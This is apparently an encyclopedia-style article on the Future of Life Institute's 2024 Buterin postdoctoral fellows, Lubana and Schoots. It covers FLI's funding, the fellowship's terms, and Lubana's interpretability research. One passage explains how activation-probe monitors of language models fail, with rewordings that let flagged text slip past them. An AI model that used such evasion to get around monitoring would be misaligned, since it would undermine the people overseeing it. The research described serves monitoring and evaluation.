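# The 2024 Vitalik Buterin Postdoctoral Fellows in AI Existential Safety

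## How the fellowship began and what research it funds

The 2024 Vitalik Buterin Postdoctoral Fellows in AI Existential Safety are two researchers: Ekdeep Singh Lubana, at Harvard University, and Nandi Schoots, at the University of Oxford. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a US nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from new technology, awards the fellowships. Lubana studies how abilities appear in AI models during training, and Schoots tries to build models whose inner workings people can understand. FLI's *2024 Annual Report* lists them and two doctoral students, Luke Bailey and Angira Sharma, as the third class of fellows in a programme that FLI opened in 2021.

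FLI was founded in 2014. Max Tegmark is its president and Anthony Aguirre its executive director. It lobbies for AI regulation in Europe and the United States, runs public contests and a podcast, and makes grants. Seed money from Elon Musk paid for what FLI describes as the world's first academic grant programme in AI safety, but the organisation stayed small for years. The Future of Life Institute's *2022 Annual Report* (2023) describes it as largely volunteer-run before 2021, with a handful of staff. Tax filings on ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute* page show that FLI took in $481,825 in contributions in 2020 and no more than $3.3 million in any earlier year.

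### Buterin's gift

In 2021 contributions came to $670.5 million.

Nearly all of that must be a single gift. ProPublica's summary of the filing does not name donors, but the Future of Life Institute's *Finances* page credits Vitalik Buterin with a "major unconditional contribution" that year and describes him as FLI's largest donor by far. Buterin is a programmer who co-founded Ethereum, one of the main cryptocurrency networks. He made the gift in Shiba Inu, a cryptocurrency that began as a joke about a breed of dog. The coin's creators had sent half of the supply to Buterin's digital wallet, and in May 2021 he started giving it away, with another part going to Covid relief in India. Fortune (2021) quoted an analyst at a cryptocurrency exchange who said people expected Buterin never to sell, because he did not need the money.

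The price of a thinly traded coin tends to fall when someone sells a very large holding, so the sale usually brings in less than the holding was worth on paper. FLI recorded a loss of $123.6 million on asset sales in 2021 and another of $90.0 million in 2022. Both losses probably came from selling Buterin's coins, though the summary figures are not detailed enough to confirm this. If they did, the gift produced about $457 million in usable money, which was still a very large sum for an organisation that had spent less than half a million dollars the year before the gift.

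FLI says that part of the gift serves as an endowment, a fund that pays for an organisation's work over many years. FLI no longer seems to hold most of this fund itself. Its net assets fell from $537.1 million at the end of 2021 to $11.6 million a year later. Its 2022 tax filing lists $379.0 million in expenses, while its annual report for the same year lists $4.4 million in spending on its activities. Such a large difference suggests that FLI transferred money to another organisation.

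The Future of Life Institute's *Financial Statements* for 2025, which include an outside auditor's opinion, also suggest that FLI's funding came from Buterin. FLI held only $4.3 million in net assets at the end of that year, and $45.2 million of its $45.4 million in revenue came from the Lightcone Foundation, a related nonprofit on whose board FLI's executive director also sits. The accounts do not state that Lightcone's money was once Buterin's, but this can readily be inferred, since FLI says on its finances page that "funds functioning as an endowment" covered the difference between its income and its spending in 2025.

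The fellowship is named after Buterin, but according to FLI he has no formal or informal role in its decisions. FLI refuses donations from governments, large technology companies, and companies trying to build artificial general intelligence.

### The launch in 2021

In June 2021 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) announced a $25 million multi-year grants programme and thanked Buterin and the "Shiba Inu Community" for making it possible. The sum was less than 4% of the contributions FLI recorded that year. The programme covered existential risks in general, which FLI defined as events that could cause human extinction or permanently and drastically curtail humanity's potential. Its remit included AI, nuclear war, engineered pandemics and an arms race in autonomous weapons, as well as research on how countries cooperate.

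FLI planned to fund projects through Shiba Inu Grants, which would be paid in dollars, and people through Buterin Fellowships. The fellowships were initially meant to range from summer programmes for high-school students to postdoctoral posts, the research jobs that scientists take after a doctorate and before a permanent position. FLI expected to open the postdoctoral fellowship in September and to support computer scientists for three years at institutions of their choice.

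The funding that opened in September 2021 was narrower. The *Future of Life Fellowships Announcement* (2021), posted on 23 September by the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a Berkeley research group, described funding for doctoral students and postdocs working on "AI existential safety" but none for schoolchildren or undergraduates. Doctoral applications closed on 29 October and postdoctoral ones a week later. The funding's name also became narrower. By the time Tegmark and two members of the grants team, Andrea Berman and Daniel Filan, presented a $25 million programme on the Future of Life Institute podcast, it was called the "AI Existential Safety Grants Program".

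The first class, in 2022, had eight doctoral fellows and one postdoctoral fellow, Nisan Stiennon, who worked at the same Berkeley center. Peter S. Park, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, was the only postdoctoral fellow in 2023. Lubana and Schoots became the third and fourth in 2024.

### What counts as AI existential safety research

The *FLI October 2021 Newsletter* (Gilgallon, 2021) announced the fellowships, which would support research on how AI could cause an existential catastrophe and research that reduces the risk. The full definition, on the Future of Life Institute's *Technical Postdoctoral Fellowships* page, keeps these two categories and adds detail that affects who can apply.

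Its first branch is analysis of the danger. A researcher might work out the most probable routes from AI to catastrophe, or which kinds of research would do most to block them. FLI's example is specifying a property of AI systems that makes catastrophe much more or less likely and providing a way to measure it. Arguing that the field's existing list of problems is misguided also qualifies.

The second branch is technical research that could, if it succeeds, help reduce existential risk from powerful AI to "extremely low levels". FLI's examples include giving AI systems objectives that do not reward deceiving their human overseers or accumulating resources, and protecting advanced systems from cyberattack. FLI also lists formal theories for analysing advanced AI, and interpretability, the study of what a trained system computes internally.

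FLI names two kinds of work that do not automatically qualify. The first is preventing lesser harms, such as collisions between self-driving cars or racial bias in software that predicts reoffending, though FLI calls this work valuable. The second is making AI systems more competent in general, for instance by improving the models that generate text or images. Either can qualify if it is part of a coherent plan for generalising the results and applying them to existential risk.

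FLI's list includes interpretability research to the extent that it helps people judge whether a system's future behaviour, perhaps in situations unlike those it has met before, could cause an existential catastrophe. Suppose a researcher studies a network that sorts images of handwritten digits and finds the parts that respond to a closed loop, which help it tell an 8 from a 3. The network cannot cause such a catastrophe, so the study would not qualify if its only aim were to help the post office read postcodes more accurately. The same study would qualify if the network were a simple test bed for a method that the researcher meant to use on systems capable of deceiving people, and there were some reason to think the method would carry over.

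So eligibility depends at least as much on the plan around an experiment as on the experiment itself. This is sensible, because researchers usually have to test a method on a small system before a large one, and a rule that admitted only studies of dangerous systems would exclude most of the people able to develop such methods. But FLI does not say what makes a plan coherent, which leaves a lot to the reviewers' judgement. A competent interpretability researcher could write a paragraph linking almost any toy network to existential risk.

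Separating safety research from work on general competence is even harder. A theory that predicts when a model will acquire an ability is as useful to a company that wants the ability sooner as it is to someone who wants to catch a dangerous ability early. FLI's wording does not exclude research with both uses, and a rule that did would be difficult to write without also excluding a good deal of safety research.

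The two main branches of this definition were almost certainly in place when Lubana and Schoots applied, because FLI used the same wording for them at the launch in 2021 and still uses it on its present page. The evidence for the examples and the two exclusions is weaker, because they come from a page that FLI has updated since 2024. They fit the older wording well, but the 2024 call may have phrased them differently.

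### The technical ideas behind the fellows' work

Both fellows study neural networks. A neural network is a program that turns numbers into other numbers through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes the total through a fixed function. For example, a unit with inputs 2 and 3 and weights 0.5 and −1 has a total of 1 − 3 = −2. If the function replaces negative numbers with zero, the unit outputs 0. If the second weight were 1 instead, the total would be 4, and the unit would pass 4 to the next layer. Large networks have billions of weights, and nearly everything a network can do depends on their values.

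Training, rather than a programmer, sets those values. It starts from random weights and shows the network many examples in batches. After each batch, the training program computes the loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's answers were. It then works out whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower the loss, and shifts the weight a little in the direction that lowers it. Over many thousands of rounds, the loss on the training examples, called the training loss, falls. A low training loss shows that the network gets those examples right, but not how it does so. Two networks with the same loss can reach their answers by different methods and then behave differently on new material.

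A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of a text, usually a word or part of a word. The model gives every possible next piece a probability, and the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the piece that actually came next. The loss is about 1.39 if that probability was one quarter, about 0.69 if it was one half, and zero if it was one. Developers first train chatbots this way, then train them further to shape how they answer.

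Most language models are transformers, which process text as a sequence of positions and let each position use information from others. In "the keys to the cabinet were", a model that used only the nearest noun would predict "was" instead of "were". At the word "cabinet", a transformer can score how relevant each earlier word is to what comes next, give "keys" a high score and use the fact that it is plural. This step is called attention, and the network learns through training which words to attend to.

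Researchers can read every weight in a network they have on their own computers, but they learn very little from them, much as a list of every connection in a brain would not explain a thought. Interpretability researchers try to explain what the network computes, partly by finding circuits, which are groups of units and connections that together carry out a recognisable piece of the computation. For example, if "Mrs Dalrymple" appears on the first page of a novel and "Mrs" turns up again later, one part of a transformer might locate the earlier "Mrs" and another might copy the word that came after it, which makes "Dalrymple" the likely next word. Together, these parts would form a circuit for repeating names.

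To test such a claim, a researcher can switch off the suspected parts. If the model stops repeating names but predicts other words as well as before, that supports the claim. The test can mislead because other parts of a network sometimes compensate for the disabled ones. A circuit that explains a model's behaviour on ordinary novels also may not explain how it handles unfamiliar kinds of text, which is the situation FLI specified in its condition for interpretability research.

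## The 2024 round: eligibility, money, selection and later changes

FLI opened its 2024 round in late 2023, accepting doctoral applications until 16 November and postdoctoral applications until 2 January 2024. A user called mmfli posted the call on the Effective Altruism Forum, which many AI safety researchers read, and invited people of any nationality and background to apply.

### Who could apply

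FLI funded fellows but did not host them, so applicants had to find a host university. Each applicant needed a mentor, normally a professor at the university where they hoped to work, who committed in writing to support their AI existential safety research if FLI awarded the fellowship. The mentor also had to make sure the fellow would have an office and a place in the local research community. According to Harvard University's listing, FLI set no geographic limits on applicants or host universities.

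The mentor rule guards against the isolation that a postdoc with outside funding can face, but it also makes the fellowship harder to get for someone who does not already know a suitable professor. All four of FLI's postdoctoral fellows so far went to Berkeley, MIT, Harvard or Oxford, although the fellowship has no geographic limits. That may reflect who applies as much as whom FLI prefers.

Students who had already started a doctorate also had to explain how the fellowship would make their safety research possible, either because they had no other funding for it or because they wanted to switch into the field. The published postdoctoral rules had no such condition, so a postdoc who could have found a salary elsewhere was still eligible.

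### What the award paid

The postdoctoral award ran for up to three years, and FLI renewed it annually if the fellow's progress report was satisfactory. For universities in the US, the UK and Canada, mmfli gave the terms as "an annual $80,000 stipend and a fund of up to $10,000" for research costs such as travel and computing. The stipend totaled $240,000 over the full three years.

It is unclear whether the $10,000 research fund was paid yearly or only once. The postdoctoral terms apply the word "annual" to the stipend, which suggests a single fund for the whole fellowship. The doctoral terms in the same call suggest a yearly fund, because their "annual funding" covered tuition, fees, a stipend of up to $40,000 and a $10,000 fund. The Future of Life Institute's current postdoctoral page lists an annual stipend and, separately, a $10,000 fund, which does not settle the question. A single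 fund is the more natural reading, and would mean a fellow could receive up to $250,000 over three years, compared with $270,000 if the fund was yearly.

FLI adjusted the amount for universities in other countries to "match local conditions". It has published no formula or example, so an applicant in Brazil or India could not have worked out the pay from the call. The adjustment did not affect either 2024 postdoc, because Harvard and Oxford are in countries where the standard amount applied.

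The standard amount has not changed since the first round. Chen and Jin, two doctoral fellows from the class of 2022, gave the same postdoctoral figures when they advertised the 2023 round. ResearchConnect's funding notice for the most recent round, *Applications Open for 2026 Vitalik Buterin PhD and Postdoctoral Fellowships*, also lists them. Prices rose over those years, so the stipend's real value fell.

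The postdoctoral fellowships were a small expense for FLI. Two stipends cost $160,000 a year, about 1.9% of the $8,447,913 that the Future of Life Institute's *Annual Report 2024* lists for grantmaking that year. The actual share of 2024 spending may differ, because FLI has not published its payments to each fellow. It may have paid only a few months of stipend that year, since postdoctoral appointments in earlier rounds began in the autumn.

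The same report lists a $250,000 grant from FLI to Encode, a youth organisation that campaigns on AI policy. That is slightly more than one postdoc's stipend for three years. FLI also gave the Federation of American Scientists $1.5 million for an 18-month project on AI and global risk, about three times the two postdocs' combined stipends over their full terms. FLI's income in 2024 was only about $85,000, barely enough to pay one postdoc for a year, and its endowment covered the rest of its spending.

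### How FLI chose

FLI announced the class in 2024. Its two doctoral fellows, Bailey and Sharma, were at Stanford and Oxford.

The rules on mentors and research topics determined who could apply, but they do not explain why FLI chose Lubana and Schoots. FLI has not published its criteria for choosing among eligible applicants, the reviewers' names, the postdoctoral application materials or the number of applicants. It has given only the year of the announcement, not the exact date.

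FLI does publish such numbers for some of its other programmes. In 2024 it invited proposals for papers on how AI might affect the United Nations' development goals, and it reported more than 100 submissions and ten grants of $15,000, so at most one proposal in ten succeeded. The same estimate can't be made for the postdoctoral fellowship, where choosing two people from 200 applicants would be far more selective than choosing two from ten.

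Without those numbers, it is also hard to say why the class was so small. Money was probably not the main reason, because a third postdoc would have added less than 1% to FLI's grantmaking spending. FLI may have received few strong applications or set a high bar, or its staff may have wanted a group small enough to know well.

### No postdoctoral class since 2024

Still, two postdocs is the most the Future of Life Institute (FLI) has ever chosen in one year. The counts below come from its postdoctoral page and its *Technical PhD Fellowships* page.

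| Class | Doctoral fellows | Postdoctoral fellows |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 8 | 1 |
| 2023 | 2 | 1 |
| 2024 | 2 | 2 |
| 2025 | 2 | 0 |
| 2026 | 3 | 0 |

FLI invited postdoctoral applications for 2026, with a deadline of 5 January. It lists three doctoral fellows from that year's round but no postdocs, and it has not explained the difference. Perhaps no applicant met its standard, the people it chose turned the offer down, or FLI updated one page and not the other. Lubana and Schoots are the most recent postdoctoral fellows it lists.

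### The employment pledge

FLI's fellowship pages now include a condition that is not in mmfli's post of the 2024 call. Fellowship winners must agree to give away half their pay if they soon go to work for certain AI companies.

The pledge covers companies that are racing to build artificial general intelligence or superintelligence and are not pushing for strong, binding regulation of AI. Artificial general intelligence usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, and superintelligence means AI that far exceeds them. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) names Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI as examples of such companies. A fellow who takes a job at one of these companies within two years of completing the fellowship, even on a safety team, must donate half of their gross pay each month, including half of any bonuses and stock options, to a charity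 that both the fellow and FLI accept.

A former fellow who joined OpenAI a year after the fellowship ended, on a salary of $300,000, would donate $12,500 of the $25,000 monthly pay before tax, or $150,000 a year. If the company also granted $120,000 in stock options each year, the fellow would donate half of those too. Because the pledge applies to gross pay, it is more demanding than it may look. If tax took 30% of the full salary, the fellow would have $60,000 of it left after the donation. If the whole donation were tax-deductible, the fellow would have $105,000 left at the same tax rate.

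The two-year limit applies to when the job starts, and FLI does not say when the donations end. Read literally, the rule would require a fellow who joined Anthropic 23 months after finishing to donate half of their pay for as long as they stayed, while one who joined two months later would owe nothing. FLI may have meant the donations to end after two years.

FLI has not said when it introduced the pledge. The pages that contain it are undated, but they also mention the pause in autumn 2026, so the present version is recent. ResearchConnect's notice for the 2026 round does not include the pledge, but a short notice on a funding site could easily leave it out. No published source shows that Lubana or Schoots signed the pledge.

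### The dispute over safety jobs at AI companies

FLI explains the pledge by saying it wants a research community "free from financial conflicts of interest" and considers a move from the fellowship to one of these companies "a net negative for humanity".

A researcher who owns stock in an AI company, or expects to, stands to lose money if a warning about its products lowers the company's value. Jacob Coxon, who worked on the early stages of model training at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. *Good people refuse to do bad things* (Antonin, 2026) recounts that Coxon left two months before any company stock would have become his, and that he pointed out he no longer had anything to gain from a higher valuation. The pledge would halve this kind of interest, but a fellow who keeps half of a large stock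 grant still has a strong reason to want the price to rise.

FLI's other reason is much more contentious, because many people who take the risk of catastrophe seriously work at these companies. Joe Carlsmith spent years at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, where he wrote about AI systems that might seek power or deceive their developers. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) announced that he was moving to help design the character of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Academics can study how a finished model behaves, but it is difficult to see how he could have done that job from a university, since the company decides what behaviour to train into the model.

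People who stay don't necessarily think the risk is small either. When Coxon resigned, Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that important members of Anthropic's staff had publicly endorsed his warning. One of them, Evan Hubinger, leads a team working on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. He believed that Anthropic was "trying its best", but conceded that it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one.

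Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern deep learning, has similar fears but draws the opposite conclusion. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Bengio (2026) grants that staff at these companies have more information and resources than outsiders. But he argues that their safety work is not slowing a dangerous race enough, partly because it sometimes conflicts with the company's main goal of releasing the next model. He wants them to join groups such as LawZero, the nonprofit he founded to build AI that stays under human control. He is therefore recruiting for his own organisation, although it would have been easier for him to keep quiet about his own field.

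Shortly before Coxon resigned, Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team to join METR, an independent organisation that evaluates the safety of AI companies' systems. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026), he argues that competition pushes every leading company to spend too little on safety, because falling behind would do them too much harm. He sees this as an industry-wide problem and thinks Anthropic has avoided a more severe incident partly through luck.

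Bengio and Benton make a good case that safety teams have not made the race safe, but FLI's claim goes further. A safety job is a net negative only if the person who takes it leaves the world worse off than if they had worked elsewhere, and a company's failure to do enough does not show that. Underspending on safety could even make one more safety researcher unusually valuable, if managers act on their findings. If managers do not, the work may mostly help the company sell its models and look responsible, and FLI could be right. None of these writers measures which happens more often. The answer probably differs between companies and jobs, but the pledge treats every job at a listed company alike.

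FLI's condition about regulation is also hard to apply. Bengio writes that the companies ask for government regulation, and that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic gave speeches to the UN Security Council very similar to his own. FLI names both companies, so it presumably does not count this as pushing for strong, binding rules. It has not said what a company would have to do to be removed from the list.

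### The pause in 2026

The pledge may not affect any new fellows for some time. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Fellowships* page, FLI will take no applications in autumn 2026. The pause covers the doctoral and postdoctoral fellowships in AI existential safety and a separate doctoral fellowship on AI governance in the US and China.

FLI's stated reason is that it wants "to reflect on the program and reassess its direction for the future". In its notice, FLI praises the research of past fellows and the institutions they have joined, but does not mention money, the pledge or the lack of recent postdocs. It has given no date for reopening. The notice concerns new applications, and FLI has announced no change to the funding of current fellows.

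## Ekdeep Singh Lubana at Harvard: predicting and monitoring what models can do

Ekdeep Singh Lubana finished a PhD in electrical engineering and computer science at the University of Michigan in 2024, then held the fellowship at Harvard's Center for Brain Science. The Future of Life Institute's *Ekdeep Singh Lubana* profile lists Hidenori Tanaka and David Krueger as his co-advisers. Tanaka trained as a theoretical physicist and, according to MATS's *Hidenori Tanaka* page, leads a Harvard group that studies the science of AI for alignment. He was presumably Lubana's day-to-day adviser, since Krueger, a machine-learning researcher, worked at Cambridge and later at Mila, an AI institute in Montreal.

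Lubana's doctoral work examined how rules for managing AI risk can fail, for instance when a model suddenly gains an ability nobody had tested for. FLI's profile lists three interests for after the PhD: improving protocols for evaluating models that give open-ended answers, using interpretability to monitor risk, and developing methods to predict "agentic capabilities", the abilities a model needs to carry out long tasks by itself.

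ML Anthology's *Lubana, Ekdeep Singh* page lists 49 entries up to 2025, though it counts some papers more than once. The five papers below cover the three interests, and none of their acknowledgements mention FLI or the fellowship. The stipend may still have paid for some of Lubana's time on them, but outsiders can't tell which results FLI funded.

Lubana has since joined Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability tools. The *Ekdeep Singh* profile on Hugging Face, a model-sharing site, lists Goodfire as Lubana's affiliation, and Goodfire has published a guest lecture by Lubana on what counts as an explanation of a language model. These pages don't date the move, but it probably happened in 2025. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025), a preprint from March, gave only a Harvard address for Lubana. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*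 (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025), first posted in June, listed Harvard, NTT Research and Goodfire. Goodfire is not one of the companies that FLI names in its employment pledge.

### Predicting when an ability appears

Lubana's main work on prediction concerns emergence, the sudden appearance of a capability as training time, data or model size increases. A new ability can surprise a company even when the model's average loss falls smoothly, because a sudden improvement on one narrow task barely changes the average.

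Some researchers think the jumps only appear because of how performance is measured. Suppose a model has to put ten words in order, and its chance of placing each word correctly rises gradually from 80% to 95%. If the words are independent, its chance of getting all ten right rises from 11% to 60%, so a test without partial credit shows a sudden jump even though the model improved steadily. Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024) reply in *A Percolation Model of Emergence* that partial credit can mislead too. The sum 10 + 11 is 21, and the answers 22 and 11 each have one digit that is off by one. A score that counts digit errors rates them equally, although 22 is off by 1 and 11 is off by 10.

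They reserve the word "emergence" for cases where performance on a task improves nonlinearly, several tasks improve at about the same time, and the improvement correlates with the model learning a structure in the data that those tasks need. To look for such cases, they invented a language whose structure they knew completely. A grammar sets the order of the parts of speech, and "type constraints" set which words can go together. In English terms, a tall man can walk to a building but a telephone can't. The vocabulary consists of codes such as "subj5" and "descriptor1496". It has 900 entities (the nouns) and 18,000 properties, both divided evenly into ten classes, so each class allows 90 × 1,800 = 162,000 pairs of entity and property. The training sentences use only 15% of these pairs, and the model has to infer the rest.

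The model was a two-layer transformer, tiny by 2024 standards. It trained on 128 new sentences per round for up to 100,000 rounds, and sentences almost never repeated. The task was to write a sentence in 80% of the examples, unscramble one in 10%, and write one containing certain words in the other 10%.

The model learned grammar first, after about 100 rounds. At around 1,000 rounds it abruptly learned which subjects, verbs and objects go together, and its accuracy on them went from almost zero to almost perfect. Soon afterwards it became much better at the other two tasks. Matching entities with their descriptive properties took far longer. The model's score stayed slightly above 10%, the result of guessing among ten classes, until about 10,000 rounds, and then rose to 30–35%. Memorising the pairs it had seen could explain a score of about 15%, or 20% at most, so it must have inferred pairs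 it had never seen.

Lubana and colleagues explain this late climb with percolation theory, which physicists use to describe how water seeps through porous rock. Their graph has a dot for every entity on the left and every property on the right, with a link between each entity and property that appeared together in the model's training data. If "man" appeared with "walk" and "tall", and "lawyer" with "walk", a path runs from "lawyer" through "walk" and "man" to "tall", and the model can infer that a lawyer may be tall. When there are few links, the dots form many small clusters and such paths are rare. Past a certain density, the clusters merge rather suddenly into one that covers much of the graph.

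The critical density is easy to work out for a random graph with N₁ dots on one side, N₂ on the other, and a probability p of a link between any two dots on opposite sides. A dot on the first side has about pN₂ neighbours on the second, and each neighbour leads to about pN₁ new dots back on the first. Two steps therefore multiply the number of dots reached by p²N₁N₂. If that product is below 1, the search peters out, and if it is above 1, the search keeps growing. The threshold is where p²N₁N₂ = 1, so:

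p = 1/√(N₁N₂)

With 100 dots on one side and 400 on the other, the threshold is 1/√40,000, or 0.5%, which is about 200 of the 40,000 possible links. At a density of 0.4%, the product is 0.64 and the islands stay small, while at 0.6% it is 1.44 and a giant island forms.

The exact formula in the paper subtracts one from each number, because a search shouldn't go back along the link it just followed. For this example it gives 1/√(99 × 399), or 0.503%, so the difference hardly matters. Lubana and colleagues derive the formula from a more general version that lets some dots have many more links than others, as common words do in real text.

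Training adds links as it goes on, so they predicted that the late climb would start after a number of rounds proportional to √(N₁N₂). They varied the number of properties from 14,800 to 38,800, and the climb started about 1.6 times later at the top of that range than at the bottom, scaling with the square root as predicted. Unscrambling did not fit the prediction. For sentences about descriptive properties, the improvement came about 4.2 times later over the same range, scaling with the 1.5th power, and the exponent rose to nearly 2 when they doubled the number of entities. They have no explanation for this.

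The formula doesn't tell us when the jump will happen either. In the main setting, √(900 × 18,000) is about 4,000, so the islands should merge once the model has seen about 4,000 different pairs. Roughly a quarter of the sentences in each batch describe an entity's properties, so the model sees that many pairs in about 130 rounds, but the climb began only after thousands of rounds. The model clearly needs to see a pair more than once to learn it. A developer could use the theory to estimate how much later a jump will come in a bigger language, but only after observing it in a smaller one.

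Applying this to a frontier model would be much harder. Lubana and colleagues wrote the language themselves, so they knew which structure to look for and how to measure it. Nobody has a similar description of the skills behind a long hacking operation, for example, and the paper does not test agentic capabilities. The researchers suggest looking for such structures in Pythia, a family of open models with saved snapshots from training. The toy language is good evidence that sudden learning can follow a simple law, but it tells us little about when any real model will acquire a given ability.

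Lubana and Kyogo Kawaguchi, a physicist at the Japanese institute RIKEN, share first authorship. According to the August 2024 preprint, Lubana had support from the US National Science Foundation while at Michigan and from a Harvard programme with NTT, a Japanese telecoms group, while at Harvard. The paper appeared in 2025 at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference.

### What sparse autoencoders miss

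An interpretability tool is a poor risk monitor if it picks up patterns that have no effect on what the model does. In 2024 many researchers had high hopes for the sparse autoencoder (SAE), which rewrites a network's internal activity as a combination of a few features, in the hope that each has a readable meaning. An encoder turns the activity x, a list of numbers, into a usually longer list z in which most entries are zero. A decoder, D, then tries to rebuild x from z. In the standard version, training minimises

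‖x − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where the first term is the rebuilding error, the second is the total size of the active features, and λ sets how much that size costs. In large models, SAEs had turned up features for the Golden Gate Bridge and for sycophantic phrases.

Menon, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, tested SAEs on small transformers that had learned artificial languages of brackets, arithmetic and simple English. The SAEs found readable features, including one that was active on adjectives and another that was active when the model needed exactly one more expression to complete a piece of arithmetic. The arithmetic feature correlated with the model's counting but didn't cause it. When the researchers forced the feature to a high value, to zero and to a low value while the model wrote, a sequence that needed four more expressions still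 got four every time, and one that needed eight got eight.

Small technical choices also greatly affected the results. When an SAE's reconstruction replaced the original activity in the English model, 92% of the output stayed valid on average with one design, but only 0.4% did when the same design rescaled its inputs and outputs differently.

As a possible remedy, Lubana added a penalty to training. If someone blends the features of two similar words, the model's output should be the same blend of its outputs for each word, and the penalty grows the further the output is from that blend. With this penalty, changing the adjective feature did change what the model wrote. But large changes made most sentences ungrammatical, and the method found such features only for adjectives, verbs and adverbs. In this small grammar, those are the words for which what comes next doesn't depend on the rest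 of the sentence.

Lubana conceived the project, is the last author and shares equal credit with Menon. BERI, a nonprofit that supports university research on existential risk, funded Menon, according to the acknowledgements. Menon and colleagues published the final version at a computational linguistics conference in April 2025.

One reason SAEs miss things, according to Hindupur and colleagues, is that each design assumes something about how a network arranges its concepts. In the common ReLU design, a feature switches on when a weighted sum passes a threshold. If a network stores temperature as a single number, one such feature can pick out "hot", above 25 degrees, and another "cold", below 10, but no single threshold can pick out "mild" without also including hot or cold temperatures. The TopK design has a different weakness. It uses the same number of features, k, for every input, even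 though some concepts take more numbers to describe than others.

Both weaknesses appeared in tests on synthetic data. ReLU features identified a concept perfectly when a straight line could separate it from the rest. When no line could, their F1 score, which falls with both false alarms and misses, was at most 0.5 out of 1. The TopK test used five concepts with between 6 and 126 dimensions. The SAE captured 80% of a concept's variation only when k was larger than the concept's number of dimensions.

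They also built an SAE called SpaDE, which measures how far the activity lies from a set of learned landmarks and lets the number of active features vary. It scored 1.0 in the test that ReLU failed. That is not very surprising, since they designed SpaDE around the properties they had put in the data, but it also gave the cleanest features on photographs from ten classes. They don't claim it is the best SAE for every purpose, and it may fail where distance doesn't separate concepts.

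Lubana is the second of four authors and shares first authorship with two of the others. In the acknowledgements, Lubana thanks Tanaka and the Harvard group for conversations and computing power. The paper appeared in 2025 at NeurIPS, another leading machine-learning conference.

Later results have been discouraging. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested four leading designs on synthetic data. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true features while explaining about 71% of the variation in the data, so an SAE can reconstruct data well and still miss most of its features. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) builds on Hindupur's analysis and considers concepts that form curved shapes, as the days of the week do when a network arranges them in a circle. A standard SAE captures such a shape with a group of features whose combinations contain it, so someone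 who inspects features one at a time could easily overlook it.

### Probes as a cheap first alarm

McKenzie and colleagues chose to monitor models with probes, which are simpler than SAEs, partly because other researchers had found SAEs unreliable for this purpose. A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's internal activity as input. These probes classified whether a conversation was high-stakes, meaning that the model's words or actions could have substantial real-world consequences. Medical and investment advice are typical cases.

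GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, wrote the training conversations. The team trained probes on one layer of Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, and tested them on different material, including medical records, mental-health conversations and requests people had written to provoke harmful answers. GPT-4o also labelled the test data. The researchers checked samples by hand and mostly agreed with the labels, but the probes may still have learned what GPT-4o labels as high stakes more than what anyone else would.

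The probes had an average AUROC above 0.91, meaning a random high-stakes conversation scored higher than a random low-stakes one at least 91% of the time. Language models with 8 to 12 billion parameters performed about as well when used as monitors, but needed around a million times as much computation. The probes need so little because they use activity that Llama has already computed to answer the user. An outside auditor who sees only the text would have to run the model again, losing most of the saving in computation.

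The probes compared less well with language models when false alarms were limited to 1% of low-stakes conversations. The best probe then caught 43% of high-stakes conversations, and the best language-model monitor caught 55%. Suppose a company handles a million conversations and 1% are high-stakes. The probe would catch 4,300 of the 10,000 and raise 9,900 false alarms, so about 70% of its alarms would be false. The language model would catch 5,500 with the same number of false alarms.

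Neither is good enough to block users automatically, and McKenzie and colleagues propose using the probe as a first filter, with a stronger monitor checking only the conversations where the probe is least certain. With one 8-billion-parameter monitor, checking 40% of conversations this way worked as well as checking all of them. Adding as few as 32 labelled examples from the setting where the probe would be used also helped noticeably.

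The probe was easy to fool. It flagged a text about someone who had collected a food delivery through the emergency exit, but stopped flagging it when the researchers deleted the word "emergency". It could also miss prompts about "responsible money laundering". Deliberate attacks are a more serious problem, and the researchers cite work on them by Luke Bailey, one of the doctoral fellows in Lubana's FLI class. A high-stakes flag also doesn't mean the model is misbehaving. The team leaves probes for scheming to future work.

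Lubana is the sixth of seven authors. According to the acknowledgements, LASR Labs, an AI safety research programme, funded the first authors. This paper also appeared at NeurIPS in 2025.

### Testing whether steering works

Some researchers want to change a model's internal activity as well as monitor it. Contrastive Activation Addition (CAA) records the activity for pairs of answers, one that shows a behaviour and one that doesn't, and averages the difference across pairs. Adding that average to the activity while the model writes should produce more of the behaviour. Inference-Time Intervention (ITI) shifts the activity of selected attention heads, which carry information between words, in a direction associated with true statements.

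In *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2024) suspected that earlier tests, many of which used multiple-choice questions, had overstated how well these methods worked. After using CAA to steer a model towards accepting correction, they asked it to authorise a change to a more formal tone. It agreed when given a choice between yes and no, but without those options it replied that it couldn't change its tone without proper authorisation.

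They want tests to use open-ended answers, take account of the model's probabilities, allow comparison between behaviours and include the unsteered model as a baseline. The probabilities matter because a single answer doesn't show how likely the alternatives were. When they steered a model towards short-term thinking and offered it a new car now or a better one in a year, its answer was to wait. But the words "latter" and "immediate" each had a 39% chance of coming next, so another run could easily have produced the opposite answer.

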